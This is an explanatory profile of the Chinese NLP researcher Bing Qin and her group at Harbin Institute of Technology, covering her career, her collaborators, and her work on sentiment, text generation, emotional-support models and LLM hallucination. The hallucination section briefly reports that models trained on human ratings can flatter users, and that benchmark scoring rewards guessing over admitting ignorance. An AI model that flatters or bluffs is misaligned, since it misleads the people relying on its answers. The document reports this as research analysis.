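# Bing Qin (秦兵): career and research at Harbin Institute of Technology

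## Who is Bing Qin, and what posts has she held?

Bing Qin (秦兵) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) in north-east China, where she directs the Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (SCIR). Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. Her earlier work was largely on sentiment analysis, which identifies the opinion or emotion in a text, and on text generation. Most of her recent work is on large language models, including the false statements they produce and the harm they can cause.

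A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. They can also fine-tune it for a narrower purpose by training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. As the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read or alter to change the model's behaviour.

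Qin's name usually comes last in a paper's list of authors. In computer science, the person who did most of the work, often a student, tends to come first, and the senior researcher who supervised it often comes last. Her entry in DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science, lists 49 conference papers for 2024 under the name *Bing Qin 0001*. She is the last author on 37 of them and the first on none. By the spring of 2025, the entry listed 63 journal articles and 211 conference papers, besides preprints. She is the senior name on a very large number of papers, but author order alone doesn't show whether she supplied the idea or the money, supervised the work each week, or read the draft.

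DBLP uses the "0001" to distinguish her from a Bing Qin at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an and another in the ophthalmology department of a hospital in Suqian. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in computational linguistics, also files her work under the Chinese form of her name. On the most recent paper on its *Bing Qin* page, from 2026, she is again listed last, after nine co-authors. One of them, Libo Qin, often publishes with her, so a citation that gives only "Qin" may refer to either of them.

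### Training and posts

Qin earned her doctorate at HIT, where she now works. A list of SCIR graduates that HIT posted in May 2014 places her in the 2000 doctoral intake. She is the only person listed in that intake and the earliest doctoral student on the list. DBLP records the degree as being from HIT's computer science department in 2005.

These sources do not give Qin's earlier degrees, her doctoral supervisor, or the years she joined the staff and became a professor. DBLP begins with her doctorate. The graduate list does not name supervisors. It gives most people's later employers in brackets, but after Qin's name it has only "TM", the code of her research group (apparently text mining). HIT's research profile lists her publications but not her degrees or dates of appointment.

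The next firm date is May 2020, when Ji (2020), in the HIT news item *Artificial Intelligence*, described her as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the School of Computer Science and as deputy director of SCIR. In 2026 the staff list of HIT's School of Artificial Intelligence gives her as director of SCIR. She became director between those dates, but neither the staff list nor the research profile says when.

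### The research centre

Qin has belonged to SCIR since its first years, when she was a student, and she now runs it. The group's list of graduates begins with her intake, and the copyright line on its website starts in 2001. Neither is a founding date, but they put the group's beginnings at around the turn of the century, close to the start of Qin's research career.

The centre has two English names with the same initials, an older one ending in "Information Retrieval" and a newer one ending in "Interactive Robotics". Harbin Institute of Technology's *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021), a page from the Faculty of Computing, uses the newer name in its heading and the older one in its first sentence. The centre's website now uses the newer name in Chinese, while the staff list gives Qin's directorship under the older one.

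HIT counted seven faculty members at the centre in 2021, four of them professors. That is a small permanent staff for a centre that, by the same account, had taken on more than 100 projects and published about 500 papers "in recent years". The rest of the group are students. HIT's directory of SCIR members had 259 entries in January 2026, although some are clearly years out of date (one member still describes himself as an undergraduate expecting to graduate in 2018).

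In January 2026 the centre's website divided it into nine groups:

- decision intelligence
- question answering
- language analysis
- dialogue technology
- knowledge mining
- text generation
- affective computing, which deals with emotion
- health intelligence
- brain-inspired computing

By July there were eight. The centre had combined decision intelligence with brain-inspired computing and renamed several others. Language analysis had become "language agents", and text generation had become "trustworthy generation" (可信生成), which kept the initials TG. The second new name fits a shift in Qin's own publications from getting computers to write at all to making what they write true, though a new name alone doesn't show that the research changed.

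Ting Liu is the other senior figure. He is a vice president of HIT, a fellow of the China Computer Federation and a chief scientist on national research projects, and several students in SCIR's directory list him as their supervisor. HIT's pages do not explain how he and Qin divide the work, so the best evidence is their papers. Liu is a co-author on 13 of Qin's 49 conference papers from 2024, listed before her on eight and after her on five. He is therefore still active in research, and the author lists do not indicate that either is the other's superior. About three quarters of Qin's papers that year did not include him as an author. This is roughly what one would expect if Qin runs the centre from day to day while Liu helps run the university, but that is only an inference from the author lists.

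### Colleagues and students

Qin wrote each of her 49 conference papers from 2024 with at least one of six more or less established colleagues, which makes her output look less surprising. Each of the six works on a recognisable set of subjects.

| Colleague | Conference papers with Qin, 2024 | Main subjects of those papers |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaocheng Feng | 14 | Hallucination, citations, translation, long inputs |
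| Ming Liu | 13 | Reasoning, knowledge graphs, images and video |
| Yanyan Zhao | 7 | Emotion, mental health, model design |
| Sendong Zhao | 7 | Medicine, molecules, model safety |
| Xiao Ding | 6 | Events and their causes, logic |
| Ruifeng Xu | 3 | Sentiment, argument, theorem proving |

(The counts add up to 50 because one paper lists both Ming Liu and Yanyan Zhao.) A typical paper lists a student first, one of these six in the middle or near the end, and Qin last. In effect, several small teams each have their own leader and share Qin as a co-author.

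Most of her close colleagues trained at the same centre. Wanxiang Che entered it as a doctoral student in 2004, Yanyan Zhao in 2007, Weinan Zhang in 2010 and Xiao Ding in 2011, and all four now work at HIT. Che is a professor and a vice director of SCIR. He has been a visiting scholar at Stanford and co-chaired the programme committee of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference in the field. He co-wrote only one of Qin's 2024 conference papers, but he also co-wrote some of her best-known work and recent papers on safety. Zhang, who works on dialogue and robots, is executive dean of the School of Artificial Intelligence.

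Yanyan Zhao is a professor who studies affective computing and was a visiting scholar at Berkeley. Ding holds the rank of researcher and studies reasoning about events. Feng received his doctorate from HIT in 2018 and is already a professor and associate dean of the School of Artificial Intelligence. He works on text generation and machine translation, and also has an appointment at Pengcheng Laboratory. Ming Liu is a professor whose work combines language with images and other kinds of data. Sendong Zhao's papers with Qin range from medical question answering to methods for making a model refuse harmful requests. Xu, alone among the six, works at HIT's Shenzhen campus.

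Qin's own students are harder to identify, because a shared paper does not prove supervision. One clear case is Xin Lu, who names Qin and Yanyan Zhao as supervisors in SCIR's directory. Lu came to HIT as an undergraduate in 2014, took a master's degree in the affective computing group and started a doctorate there in August 2020. Lu wrote a paper with both supervisors and three others on how a language model's design affects its basic abilities. It appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Lu's directory entry still describes a doctoral student and lists no later employer.

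Four better-known researchers have written papers with Qin, but the sources don't establish whether she supervised them. Duyu Tang wrote with her on sentiment and was still publishing with her in 2025. Feng is the colleague described above. Lei Huang is first author of the group's survey of hallucination, and Weixiang Zhao is first author of several of its safety papers. Qin may well have supervised some or all of them, since she is regularly listed last on their papers. However, DBLP doesn't record supervisors, and Feng's entry on the staff list gives the year of his doctorate but not his supervisor.

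The 2014 graduate list, by contrast, shows where people went but not who supervised them. At least six later doctoral students have the same "TM" code as Qin. Among them, Yanyan Zhao stayed at HIT, Ruifang He went to Tianjin University and Muyu Zhang joined the internet company Tencent in Shenzhen. They came from Qin's old group at a time when she may have been on its staff, but this doesn't establish that they were her students. Other graduates of the centre went to Baidu, Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and the speech and language company iFLYTEK.

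iFLYTEK is also the company with the best-documented tie to Qin's own work. SCIR has a joint laboratory with it, known as HFL. Two iFLYTEK researchers, Shijin Wang and Guoping Hu, were her co-authors in 2019, and one or other of them is on at least five of the preprints she put out in the first three months of 2025. With Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, the link is to the centre more than to her: SCIR's directory has Haifeng Wang, a Baidu vice president, as a visiting professor, in an entry that nobody seems to have revised for some time.

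### Society posts, grants and honours

Qin's main offices outside the university are in the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, the national society for her field. She is one of several standing members of its council (常务理事). HIT's English staff list gives this title as "Executive Director", which could suggest that she runs the society. She also heads its committee on affective computing, and seems to have done so from the start. The society's *第一届中国情感计算大会* (2021), the programme of the First Chinese Conference on Affective Computing, lists her as the committee's director while the society was still setting it up. Ruifeng Xu was its secretary-general. Qin also chaired the conference's opening lecture, on affective computing and psychology. A year earlier, Ji listed her as deputy director of the society's committee on language and knowledge computing.

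HIT lists her as the leader of a key project of the National Natural Science Foundation of China and of work under the science ministry's Key R&D Program. For the Key R&D work, the English translation again gives her a larger role than the Chinese. The English term is "Project Leader", while the Chinese term means the head of a 课题, one of the topics into which a project in that program is divided. The list doesn't include the grants' titles, dates or amounts.

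Qin's honours measure different things. The 2020 "Women in AI" list was based on data from AMiner, a system that mines scientific publications. Two research bodies at Tsinghua University and the Beijing institute known as Zhiyuan used the data to pick the world's 2,000 most influential AI scholars, then listed the women among them. Ji reports that there were 179 women, or 9% of the total, and that 12 of them were Chinese. Qin's place on the list is evidence that other researchers used her published work, but no jury assessed its quality.

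HIT also says she was on the scientific publisher Elsevier's list of highly cited scholars every year from 2020 to 2023. That list is based on citation counts, so it overlaps heavily with the AMiner list. Every author of a paper gets credit for its citations, so someone who is last author on dozens of papers a year gathers them faster than someone who writes two alone. HIT lists her among the women in technology selected by the business magazine *Forbes* in 2020, but HIT doesn't give the selection criteria.

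Ji credits Qin with a first and a second prize in Heilongjiang's science and technology awards, which the provincial government gives for finished work, but doesn't give the years or projects. HIT's account of SCIR lists a provincial first prize for scientific progress and a provincial second prize for a technical invention, which may be the same two. It also lists a second prize in the national awards, but HIT credits that to the centre without naming anyone, so it doesn't belong on Qin's own list.

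In December 2010 the centre's Language Technology Platform, software for analysing Chinese text, won the Chinese Information Processing Society's Qian Weichang first prize. Jun Lang's *Awards*, a page by a former doctoral student at SCIR, lists the nine people who shared it. Ting Liu is first, Che second, and "Bin Qin", surely a misspelling of Bing Qin, fourth.

The most recent honour is a 2025 best paper award from the Signal Processing Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. SCIR announced in January 2026 that HFL, the joint laboratory with iFLYTEK, had won it. iFLYTEK (2026) identified the winning paper as *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019), said it had over 1,900 citations, and presented it as the work of iFLYTEK's own research institute, without mentioning Harbin. The preprint, however, lists seven authors: Che,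 Liu and Qin (the fourth author) from SCIR, three from iFLYTEK, and the first author, Yiming Cui, who belonged to both.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by guessing parts of a text that the training program has hidden. For Chinese, the program had hidden single characters. But most Chinese words have two or more characters, so the model could often guess a hidden character from the rest of the word. Cui and colleagues made the exercise harder by hiding all the characters of a word together, and found that models trained this way did significantly better on the Chinese tasks they tried. They released the models for anyone to use, and by iFLYTEK's count more than 10,000 people have since starred the project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Qin can fairly claim a part in that work, but she is in the middle of the author list, neither first nor in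 the senior position at the end, so the award is weaker evidence about her own research than the papers that list her last.

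## What did her early work on sentiment and text generation contribute?

Aspect-level sentiment classification judges the opinion a sentence expresses about one thing, which NLP researchers call an "aspect", such as the screen or the battery in "The screen is superb but the battery dies by noon". A program that gives this whole sentence one score would put it near zero, much like a sentence with no opinion, because the praise and the complaint roughly cancel. Someone reading that score couldn't tell whether buyers like the battery.

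Qin worked on this problem with Duyu Tang and Ting Liu. Their main paper on it appeared in 2016, after papers on single words (2014) and whole reviews (2015). Tang is first author of all three. Qin is last author of the 2014 paper and second of three authors on the other two.

### Words and whole reviews

Neural networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words around it, so words that appear in the same contexts get similar vectors. That usually helps, but "good" and "bad" appear in almost exactly the same contexts, so a sentiment program that relies on these vectors can barely tell them apart. In *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2014), Tang, Wei and colleagues changed the training to make the vectors for such pairs less similar.

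They started from an older method that compares a real phrase t with a damaged copy t′, in which a random word has replaced the middle one. The network gives each phrase a score f, and training reduces the loss

max(0, 1 − f(t) + f(t′))

which reaches zero only when the real phrase scores at least one point higher than the damaged one. This teaches the network which words fit where, and nothing about mood. Tang and colleagues added a second score for sentiment, with a similar loss that rewards the network when the real phrase's score matches the mood of its tweet better than the damaged phrase's score does. The moods cost nothing to label. The training set was 10 million tweets from April 2013, half with a smiling emoticon and half with a frowning one.

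Tang and colleagues tested the new vectors by sorting tweets from SemEval 2013, a public competition, into positive and negative. The vectors scored 84.98 out of 100 on macro-F1, which balances missed tweets against false alarms in both classes. Vectors from word2vec, a standard method of the time, scored 76.31 after training on the same tweets as the new vectors. The researchers also rebuilt the competition's winning system, which used opinion dictionaries and many hand-designed features. It scored 84.73 alone and 86.58 when combined with the new vectors. A classifier that learned directly from the emoticon tweets scored only 63.84, so emoticons are apparently poor labels for whole tweets, even though they give useful hints about the words in them.

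The separation was far from complete. For words in one opinion dictionary, 77% of the hundred nearest neighbours had the same polarity, compared with 66% for word2vec and 50% expected by chance. Even so, Tang, Wei and colleagues combined the vectors with hand-designed features in *Coooolll*, which came second among 45 systems on the new tweets in the 2014 competition.

Tang, Qin and Liu (2015) reported in *Document Modeling with Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sentiment Classification* that the same vectors did worse than ordinary ones on long reviews. Predictions of Yelp restaurant ratings, on a five-point scale, were right 55.4% of the time with the 2014 vectors and 56.8% with ordinary ones. The gap was wider for film reviews rated on a ten-point scale, at 26.2% against 31.9%. The researchers blamed the 2014 training, which had assigned every phrase the sentiment of the whole text. That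 is tolerable for a tweet, but a long review is full of negations and contrasts.

Their remedy was to build up the meaning of a review from its sentences. One network turns each sentence into a vector. A second, recurrent network goes through those vectors in order and keeps a running summary h, which it updates at each sentence:

hₜ = tanh(iₜ ⊙ gₜ + fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁)

The new material gₜ comes from the current sentence and the old summary. The gates iₜ and fₜ hold numbers between 0 and 1. iₜ sets how much new material to let in, and fₜ sets how much of the old summary to keep. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in matching positions.

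The best version predicted 67.6% of the 2015 Yelp ratings correctly, against 62.4% for the strongest older classifier, and 45.3% of the film review ratings, against 40.9%. The gates were mostly responsible for these results. A recurrent network without them scored only 38.3% on Yelp, because the influence of the early sentences faded before the network reached the end. Always guessing the most common rating scored 36.9%, and averaging the sentence vectors scored 61.4%.

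### Opinion about one feature

Even a more accurate score for a whole review doesn't show what the reviewer thought of the battery and the screen separately. To judge each feature, Tang, Qin and Liu (2016), in *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network*, used a memory network with attention, which lets a network give some inputs more weight than others. They borrowed attention from machine translation and the memory network from question answering.

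The network stores the vectors m₁, m₂, … of all the words except the aspect, whose own vector is v. It then computes:

gᵢ = tanh(W[mᵢ; v] + b)

αᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

vec = Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ

The first line joins a word's vector to the aspect's vector and scores how much the word matters to that aspect, with W and b learned in training. The second turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The third multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds the results.

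Suppose the aspect is "battery" in the sentence about the screen, which has nine other words. As a made-up example, let the score g be 0.9 for "dies", 0 for "superb" and −0.8 for each of the other seven. The weights are then 0.37 for "dies", 0.15 for "superb" and 0.07 for each of the rest. Suppose also that each word's vector is a single number: +1 for "superb", −1 for "dies" and 0 for everything else. The weighted sum is 0.15 − 0.37 = −0.22, a negative opinion of the battery. If the aspect were "screen", the scores of "superb" and "dies" would swap and the sum would be +0.22. Equal weights would give zero for both aspects, so they would fail in the same way as the single score.

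One round of this calculation (a "hop") is often too crude, so the network adds the result to a transformed copy of the aspect vector and repeats the calculation up to nine times with the same W and b.

Unlike the invented weights, the network's real weights favored the wrong word in "great food but the service was dreadful!" With "food" as the aspect, the fifth hop gave "dreadful" a weight of 0.43 and "great" only 0.20, and the network wrongly classified the opinion of the food as negative. Tang and colleagues fixed this case by multiplying each word's vector by 1 − l/n, where l is the word's distance from the aspect and n is the length of the sentence. (In the battery sentence, the vector for "dies" would be multiplied by 0.9 and the vector for "superb", three words away, by 0.7.) "Great" then got 0.32 and "dreadful" 0.19, and the network classified the opinion correctly.

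They tested the network on laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval 2014, with positive, negative and neutral as the possible answers. The memory network's figures are for the version without distances.

| Method | Laptops, % correct | Restaurants, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 53.45 | 65.00 |
| Equal weight for every word | 61.22 | 71.33 |
| LSTM (a gated recurrent network) | 66.45 | 74.28 |
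| LSTM that takes the aspect into account | 68.13 | 75.63 |
| Memory network, one hop | 67.66 | 76.10 |
| Memory network, best number of hops | 72.37 | 80.95 |
| Older classifier with hand-designed features | 72.10 | 80.89 |

The last two rows are effectively tied. The memory network leads by only one or two cases in each test set, out of 638 for laptops and 1,120 for restaurants, and that lead uses the best of nine versions for each set. Still, the network matched the older classifier without needing its grammatical parser or opinion dictionaries. It also trained faster than the basic LSTM, taking 29 seconds with nine hops for one pass over the restaurant data, compared with 417 seconds.

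The model made mistakes because it weighed words one at a time. It made errors on "dessert was also to die for!", where "die for" is praise that neither word expresses alone, and on a description of dinner as "never disappointing".

### Essays and basketball reports

Qin's main partner in text generation was Xiaocheng Feng. Feng later classified a 2015 essay system that Qin and Tang had worked on as one of the methods that reuse templates or patterns from existing text. *Topic-to-Essay Generation with Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Feng, Liu and colleagues with Qin as corresponding author, presented a network that wrote a Chinese paragraph word by word from five topic words. The team collected 305,000 paragraphs from school compositions with high marks and 55,000 texts from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

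Such a network tends to dwell on one or two topics and forget the others. Feng and colleagues gave it a running tally C of how much each topic still needed to appear. Every topic j starts at 1, and after each word the tally changes to

Cₜ,ⱼ = Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ − αₜ,ⱼ / φⱼ

where α is the attention that the topic has just received and φ is a learned estimate of its importance. An important topic therefore runs down slowly. The network multiplies each topic's next attention score by its tally, which shifts attention towards whatever it has neglected.

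Five experts rated 200 essays from 1 to 5 on coverage of all the topics, relevance, fluency and coherence. The new system averaged 3.69. The same network with attention but no tally averaged 3.02, and the best competing system, which the team adapted from a dialogue system, averaged 3.43. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. The new system scored 4.43 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written text, though two good essays on the same five words may share few phrases.

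The remaining faults were repetition and self-contradiction. One sample, on the words "now", "future", "dream", "science" and "culture", got high marks for coverage and relevance. It is a series of exhortations, with three calls to study and three mentions of the motherland, and contains almost no facts that could be checked for accuracy.

A basketball report is easier to check. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Table-to-Text Generation with Effective Hierarchical Encoder on Three Dimensions*, used ROTOWIRE, a collection of statistics from American professional games, each with a human-written report of about 340 words. Earlier networks took in the table as a set or one long list of entries, and so lost track of what stood next to what. Gong and colleagues had theirs compute three versions of every cell:

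- The row version relates the cell to the same player's other figures. A writer needs this to say that Al Jefferson, with 18 points and 12 rebounds, had a "double-double" (ten or more in two categories).
- The column version compares the cell with other players' figures of the same kind, which shows whether 18 points is a lot in this game.
- The time version looks at the player's last few games, so that the report can mention a second double-double in three games.

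Another component weights the three versions and combines them into one vector per cell. The network then averages the cell vectors in each row to get a vector for each player or team. As it generates text, it first selects a row and then a cell within that row.

According to an extraction program, 91.5% of the facts in the new reports matched the table, compared with 87.5% for the best rival network and 74.8% for the baseline. BLEU improved less, from the rival's 16.50 to 16.85. Removing any one of the three versions changed most measures only slightly. Three graduates who knew basketball then counted the facts in sentences from 30 games.

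| Text | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Share contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 3.91 | 1.23 | 24% |
| Best rival network | 5.15 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Gong and colleagues | 3.63 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Human writers | 3.48 | 0.19 | 5% |
| Fixed template | 7.83 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column, calculated by dividing the other two, makes the improvement over the best rival system look smaller. Errors per sentence fell by almost half, but partly because each sentence contained fewer facts. About one fact in nine was still wrong. Gong and colleagues don't classify their network's errors. The human writers' errors were mostly wrong shooting percentages or winning margins, while the baseline's output included a double-double that the player did not have.

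The template, which inserts numbers into ready-made sentences, made no mistakes. The three graduates also found its reports more grammatical and concise than the networks', but less coherent. The group kept working on the networks' accuracy. DBLP lists a 2020 paper by Gong, Feng, Qin and others on "data understanding and verification" for the same task.

### Emotion in large language models

General-purpose LLMs have since taken over most of these tasks. A user can give one model the battery, essay and basketball examples without training a network for any of them. Qin's group has also turned to LLMs, and her 2024 papers on DBLP include a survey of LLMs in sentiment analysis and a method for improving their judgements with examples in the prompt. The systems described above are now mainly of historical interest, and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

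The interest in emotion carried over to work on LLMs, but fine-tuning an LLM on emotional tasks can damage its other abilities. In *Both Matter*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 88 existing datasets into 15 tasks that involve recognising emotion, understanding it (what caused it, or whether a remark is ironic) and expressing it in a reply. They trained on 268,234 examples.

Their method leaves the model's original weights W₀ alone and adds eight small sets of new ones beside them. For an input x, a layer of the network computes

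h = W₀x + Σᵢ βᵢBᵢAᵢx

where each BᵢAᵢ is one of the additions and a small "router" sets the weights βᵢ. On emotional examples, the router learns which additions to use. On 5,000 general examples, training pushes every βᵢ towards zero, so that the original model answers more or less by itself. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Recognising | Understanding | Expressing | World knowledge | General reasoning |
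|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.81 | 24.88 | 11.89 | 46.97 | 33.56 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 46.31 | 45.01 | 11.58 | 24.28 | 14.07 |
| One addition, no router | 74.62 | 65.78 | 19.39 | 36.73 | 31.07 |
| Eight additions with router | 76.85 | 68.93 | 21.01 | 46.15 | 35.56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's score on the four-option multiple-choice knowledge test to about chance. Most of the emotional gain came from the data, since a single addition achieves nearly all of it. The router mainly helped by preserving the model's other abilities. The tests also measure less than the term "emotional intelligence" suggests. The scores for understanding and expressing count overlap with a reference answer, so a kind reply in different words would score poorly. Some of the rise in recognition, from 20% to 77%, probably came from the model learning the answer format the tests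 require.

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) examines how LLMs choose a strategy at each turn of a conversation meant to comfort someone, such as asking a question or offering advice. LLMs often choose badly and overuse certain strategies. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on one good reply per turn without showing why another would be worse.

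The team therefore built pairs of better and worse replies. They took 100 existing conversations and had language models play both the distressed person and the supporter, branching at each turn to try different strategies. Another model scored the replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy, with a separate weight on strategy. The search followed promising branches further and passed the scores back up the tree. It produced 423 conversations with 14,383 utterances, more than half of them examples of what not to say. Training then reduced the loss

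−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

r₊ is the probability that the model now gives the better reply, divided by the probability before training, and r₋ is the same ratio for the worse reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

On three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this approach led to suitable strategies more often than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the models overused particular strategies less. Qin's group has since worked on longer exchanges, including psychological counselling over several sessions (DBLP entry, June 2025).

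It is less certain how well the training data reflect what people find comforting. Human evaluators compared 100 of the pairs. On strategy, they agreed with the scoring model 61% of the time and favored the other reply 15% of the time. On empathy, they agreed only 46% of the time, and in 33% of the comparisons they found more empathy in the reply that models are trained to avoid.

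## How did she come to work on hallucination, and what did that work find?

Qin came to hallucination through text generation. Once neural networks could write fluently, their worst remaining fault was factual error, as in the 2019 basketball reports. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on the same fault in automatic summaries. Yichong Huang was the first of its four authors and Qin the last. Her centre renamed its text generation group in 2026, about five years after this change in research.

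Abstractive summarizers write new sentences instead of copying existing ones, so they can introduce errors. Studies in the survey found factual errors in up to 30% of abstractive summaries. In one example, a news article reports a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries. The summary describes a "powerful" earthquake in central Italy that killed at least seven people. Huang and colleagues call "central" an intrinsic error because it contradicts the article. They call the deaths an extrinsic error because the article neither supports nor contradicts them, although "no immediate reports of injuries" comes close to contradicting them.

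The usual scores missed such errors because they counted words shared with a human summary. For example, "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii" share nearly all their words. Newer checks compared the facts in the article and the summary, tested whether the article logically implied the summary, or used each text to answer the same questions and compared the answers. In one comparison, even the best method had a correlation of no more than 0.5 with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

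### The hallucination survey

These definitions require a source text to compare the output with, and someone who asks a chatbot who invented the telephone doesn't supply one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a new way to classify LLM hallucinations in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The survey came out as a preprint in November 2023 and was later published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. Its first author is Lei Huang, who also led the papers on citations and retrieval heads described below. Qin is tenth of eleven authors, just before Ting Liu.

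In their scheme, a factuality hallucination conflicts with the facts about the world, or nobody can verify it. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, from a supplied text or from the model's own reasoning. The examples are theirs:

| Kind | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | Wrong entity | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. (It was Alexander Graham Bell.) |
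| Factuality: contradiction | Wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb. (He improved earlier designs.) |
| Factuality: fabrication | Unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. |
| Factuality: fabrication | Overclaim | People widely recognize the tower as the start of the green architecture movement. |
| Faithfulness | Instruction | The user wants "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish, and the model answers "Paris". |
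| Faithfulness | Context | The supplied text has the Nile rising in the Great Lakes region, but the summary has it rising in mountain ranges. |
| Faithfulness | Logic | 2x = 8, therefore x = 3. |

The two kinds can overlap, as with "x = 3", which is false and also inconsistent with the step before it. A model can also be faithful to a supplied text that is wrong. The division is most useful for choosing how to check for errors, since some require outside knowledge to detect and others are visible in the conversation itself.

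Huang and colleagues trace hallucinations to three stages, and match remedies to each.

**Data.** Training text repeats popular mistakes, such as the one about the light bulb, and contains biases. For example, a model summarizing news about a "Dr. Kim" added that Kim was from South Korea. Rare or recent facts and copyrighted material may be missing. Developers can filter the training text, correct particular facts by editing the model's weights, or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Filtering is hard at scale, and repeated edits can damage the model. Retrieval can introduce new errors. One system, asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, retrieved a text about high altitudes and answered 95°C.

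Some hallucinations come from how a model is trained. It learns to predict the next word after correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, so an early error can lead to others. Fine-tuning usually trains the model to answer every question, including those it lacks the knowledge to answer. Human raters sometimes prefer agreement to truth, so training on their ratings can lead the model to flatter users. Suggested remedies include new network designs, better human ratings and changes to the model's activations. The survey found little research on the mismatch between a model's knowledge and the answers it is fine-tuned to give.

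**Inference** is the stage at which the trained model produces its answer. The program usually picks each word partly at random, and more randomness brings both variety and mistakes. The model may also focus on the words it has just written and neglect the source. One group of remedies adjusts the probabilities of the next word to favor facts or the supplied text. Another has the model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them and revise the draft. This second method takes time and depends on the model recognizing its own mistakes.

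To detect factual errors, a program can split an answer into single claims and look each one up. Without a reference source, it can look for signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities on important words or different answers to a repeated question. For faithfulness, the survey keeps the three kinds of check from 2021 and adds measures of uncertainty and judgements by another LLM.

### What later surveys kept and changed

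Researchers haven't settled on one way to classify hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses both the factuality–faithfulness split and the older intrinsic–extrinsic pair. It calls naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* an intrinsic hallucination and naming the wrong capital for Saudi Arabia a "factual contradiction", although both are the same kind of mistake. It reports that Saxena and Bhattacharyya used only the older pair in a 2024 survey, and that Cossio proposed a longer list in 2025 that includes confusion about time and ethical violations.

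Alansari and Luqman also expand the three stages to six: data, network design, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. Most of these only divide the old stages more finely, but evaluation is new. They are concerned that common scores miss false statements, so developers don't notice them.

Scoring can also encourage false statements directly. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by such scores will therefore favor models that guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing at a probability p of being right pays only when

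p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The 2024 survey covers half of this problem, since it lists as a cause fine-tuning that never lets a model decline to answer. It describes benchmarks that measure accuracy but doesn't list them as a cause. This is its most important gap, because better data and better retrieval won't remove the incentive to guess that these benchmarks create.

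### Answers with citations

Citations help readers catch false statements, though they don't prevent them. If a citation points to a long document, the reader still has to find the right passage. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to copy out the supporting passages first and then write its answer from them.

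For training data, they took real Google queries, retrieved five documents for each, and had ChatGPT write answers with citations and extract the passages supporting each statement. Filtering left nearly 8,000 examples. Training on these taught the model the two steps, but its answers sometimes disagreed with the passages it had copied. A second training stage therefore used pairs of better and worse answers based on the same passages, with the same loss as the group's later work on emotional support. The worse answers came from a smaller or weaker model without this training.

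The tests measured recall (how many statements the cited documents fully support) and precision (how many citations support their statement). The score F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the F1 scores, with Llama 2 in its version with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Ambiguous factual questions | Open-ended explanations | Questions with lists as answers |
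|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 71.22 | 48.22 | 20.44 |
| Llama 2, trained to answer with citations | 65.61 | 41.15 | 21.35 |
| Llama 2, trained to copy passages first | 67.44 | 46.17 | 22.54 |
| Llama 2, both stages | 73.59 | 56.92 | 24.79 |

The second stage contributed more than copying the passages did. The paper's headline improvement of 14.21% is the average relative gain over ChatGPT, or about five points in absolute terms. But the answers were not generally more correct. On the open-ended questions, they contained 9.18% of the expected points, compared with 12.47% for ChatGPT.

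Human evaluators also found that about 6% to 14% of the copied passages, depending on the test set, did not come from the cited document. A simple text search would catch most of these. The F1 score is based on whole documents, so it doesn't measure whether the passages are enough on their own. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) casts some doubt on whether they are. In tests of four models with equal amounts of cited text, switching from fine-grained citations to the best size improved attribution by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. In one failure, the short extract separated the name "Alberic III" from the relationship that the answer depended on.

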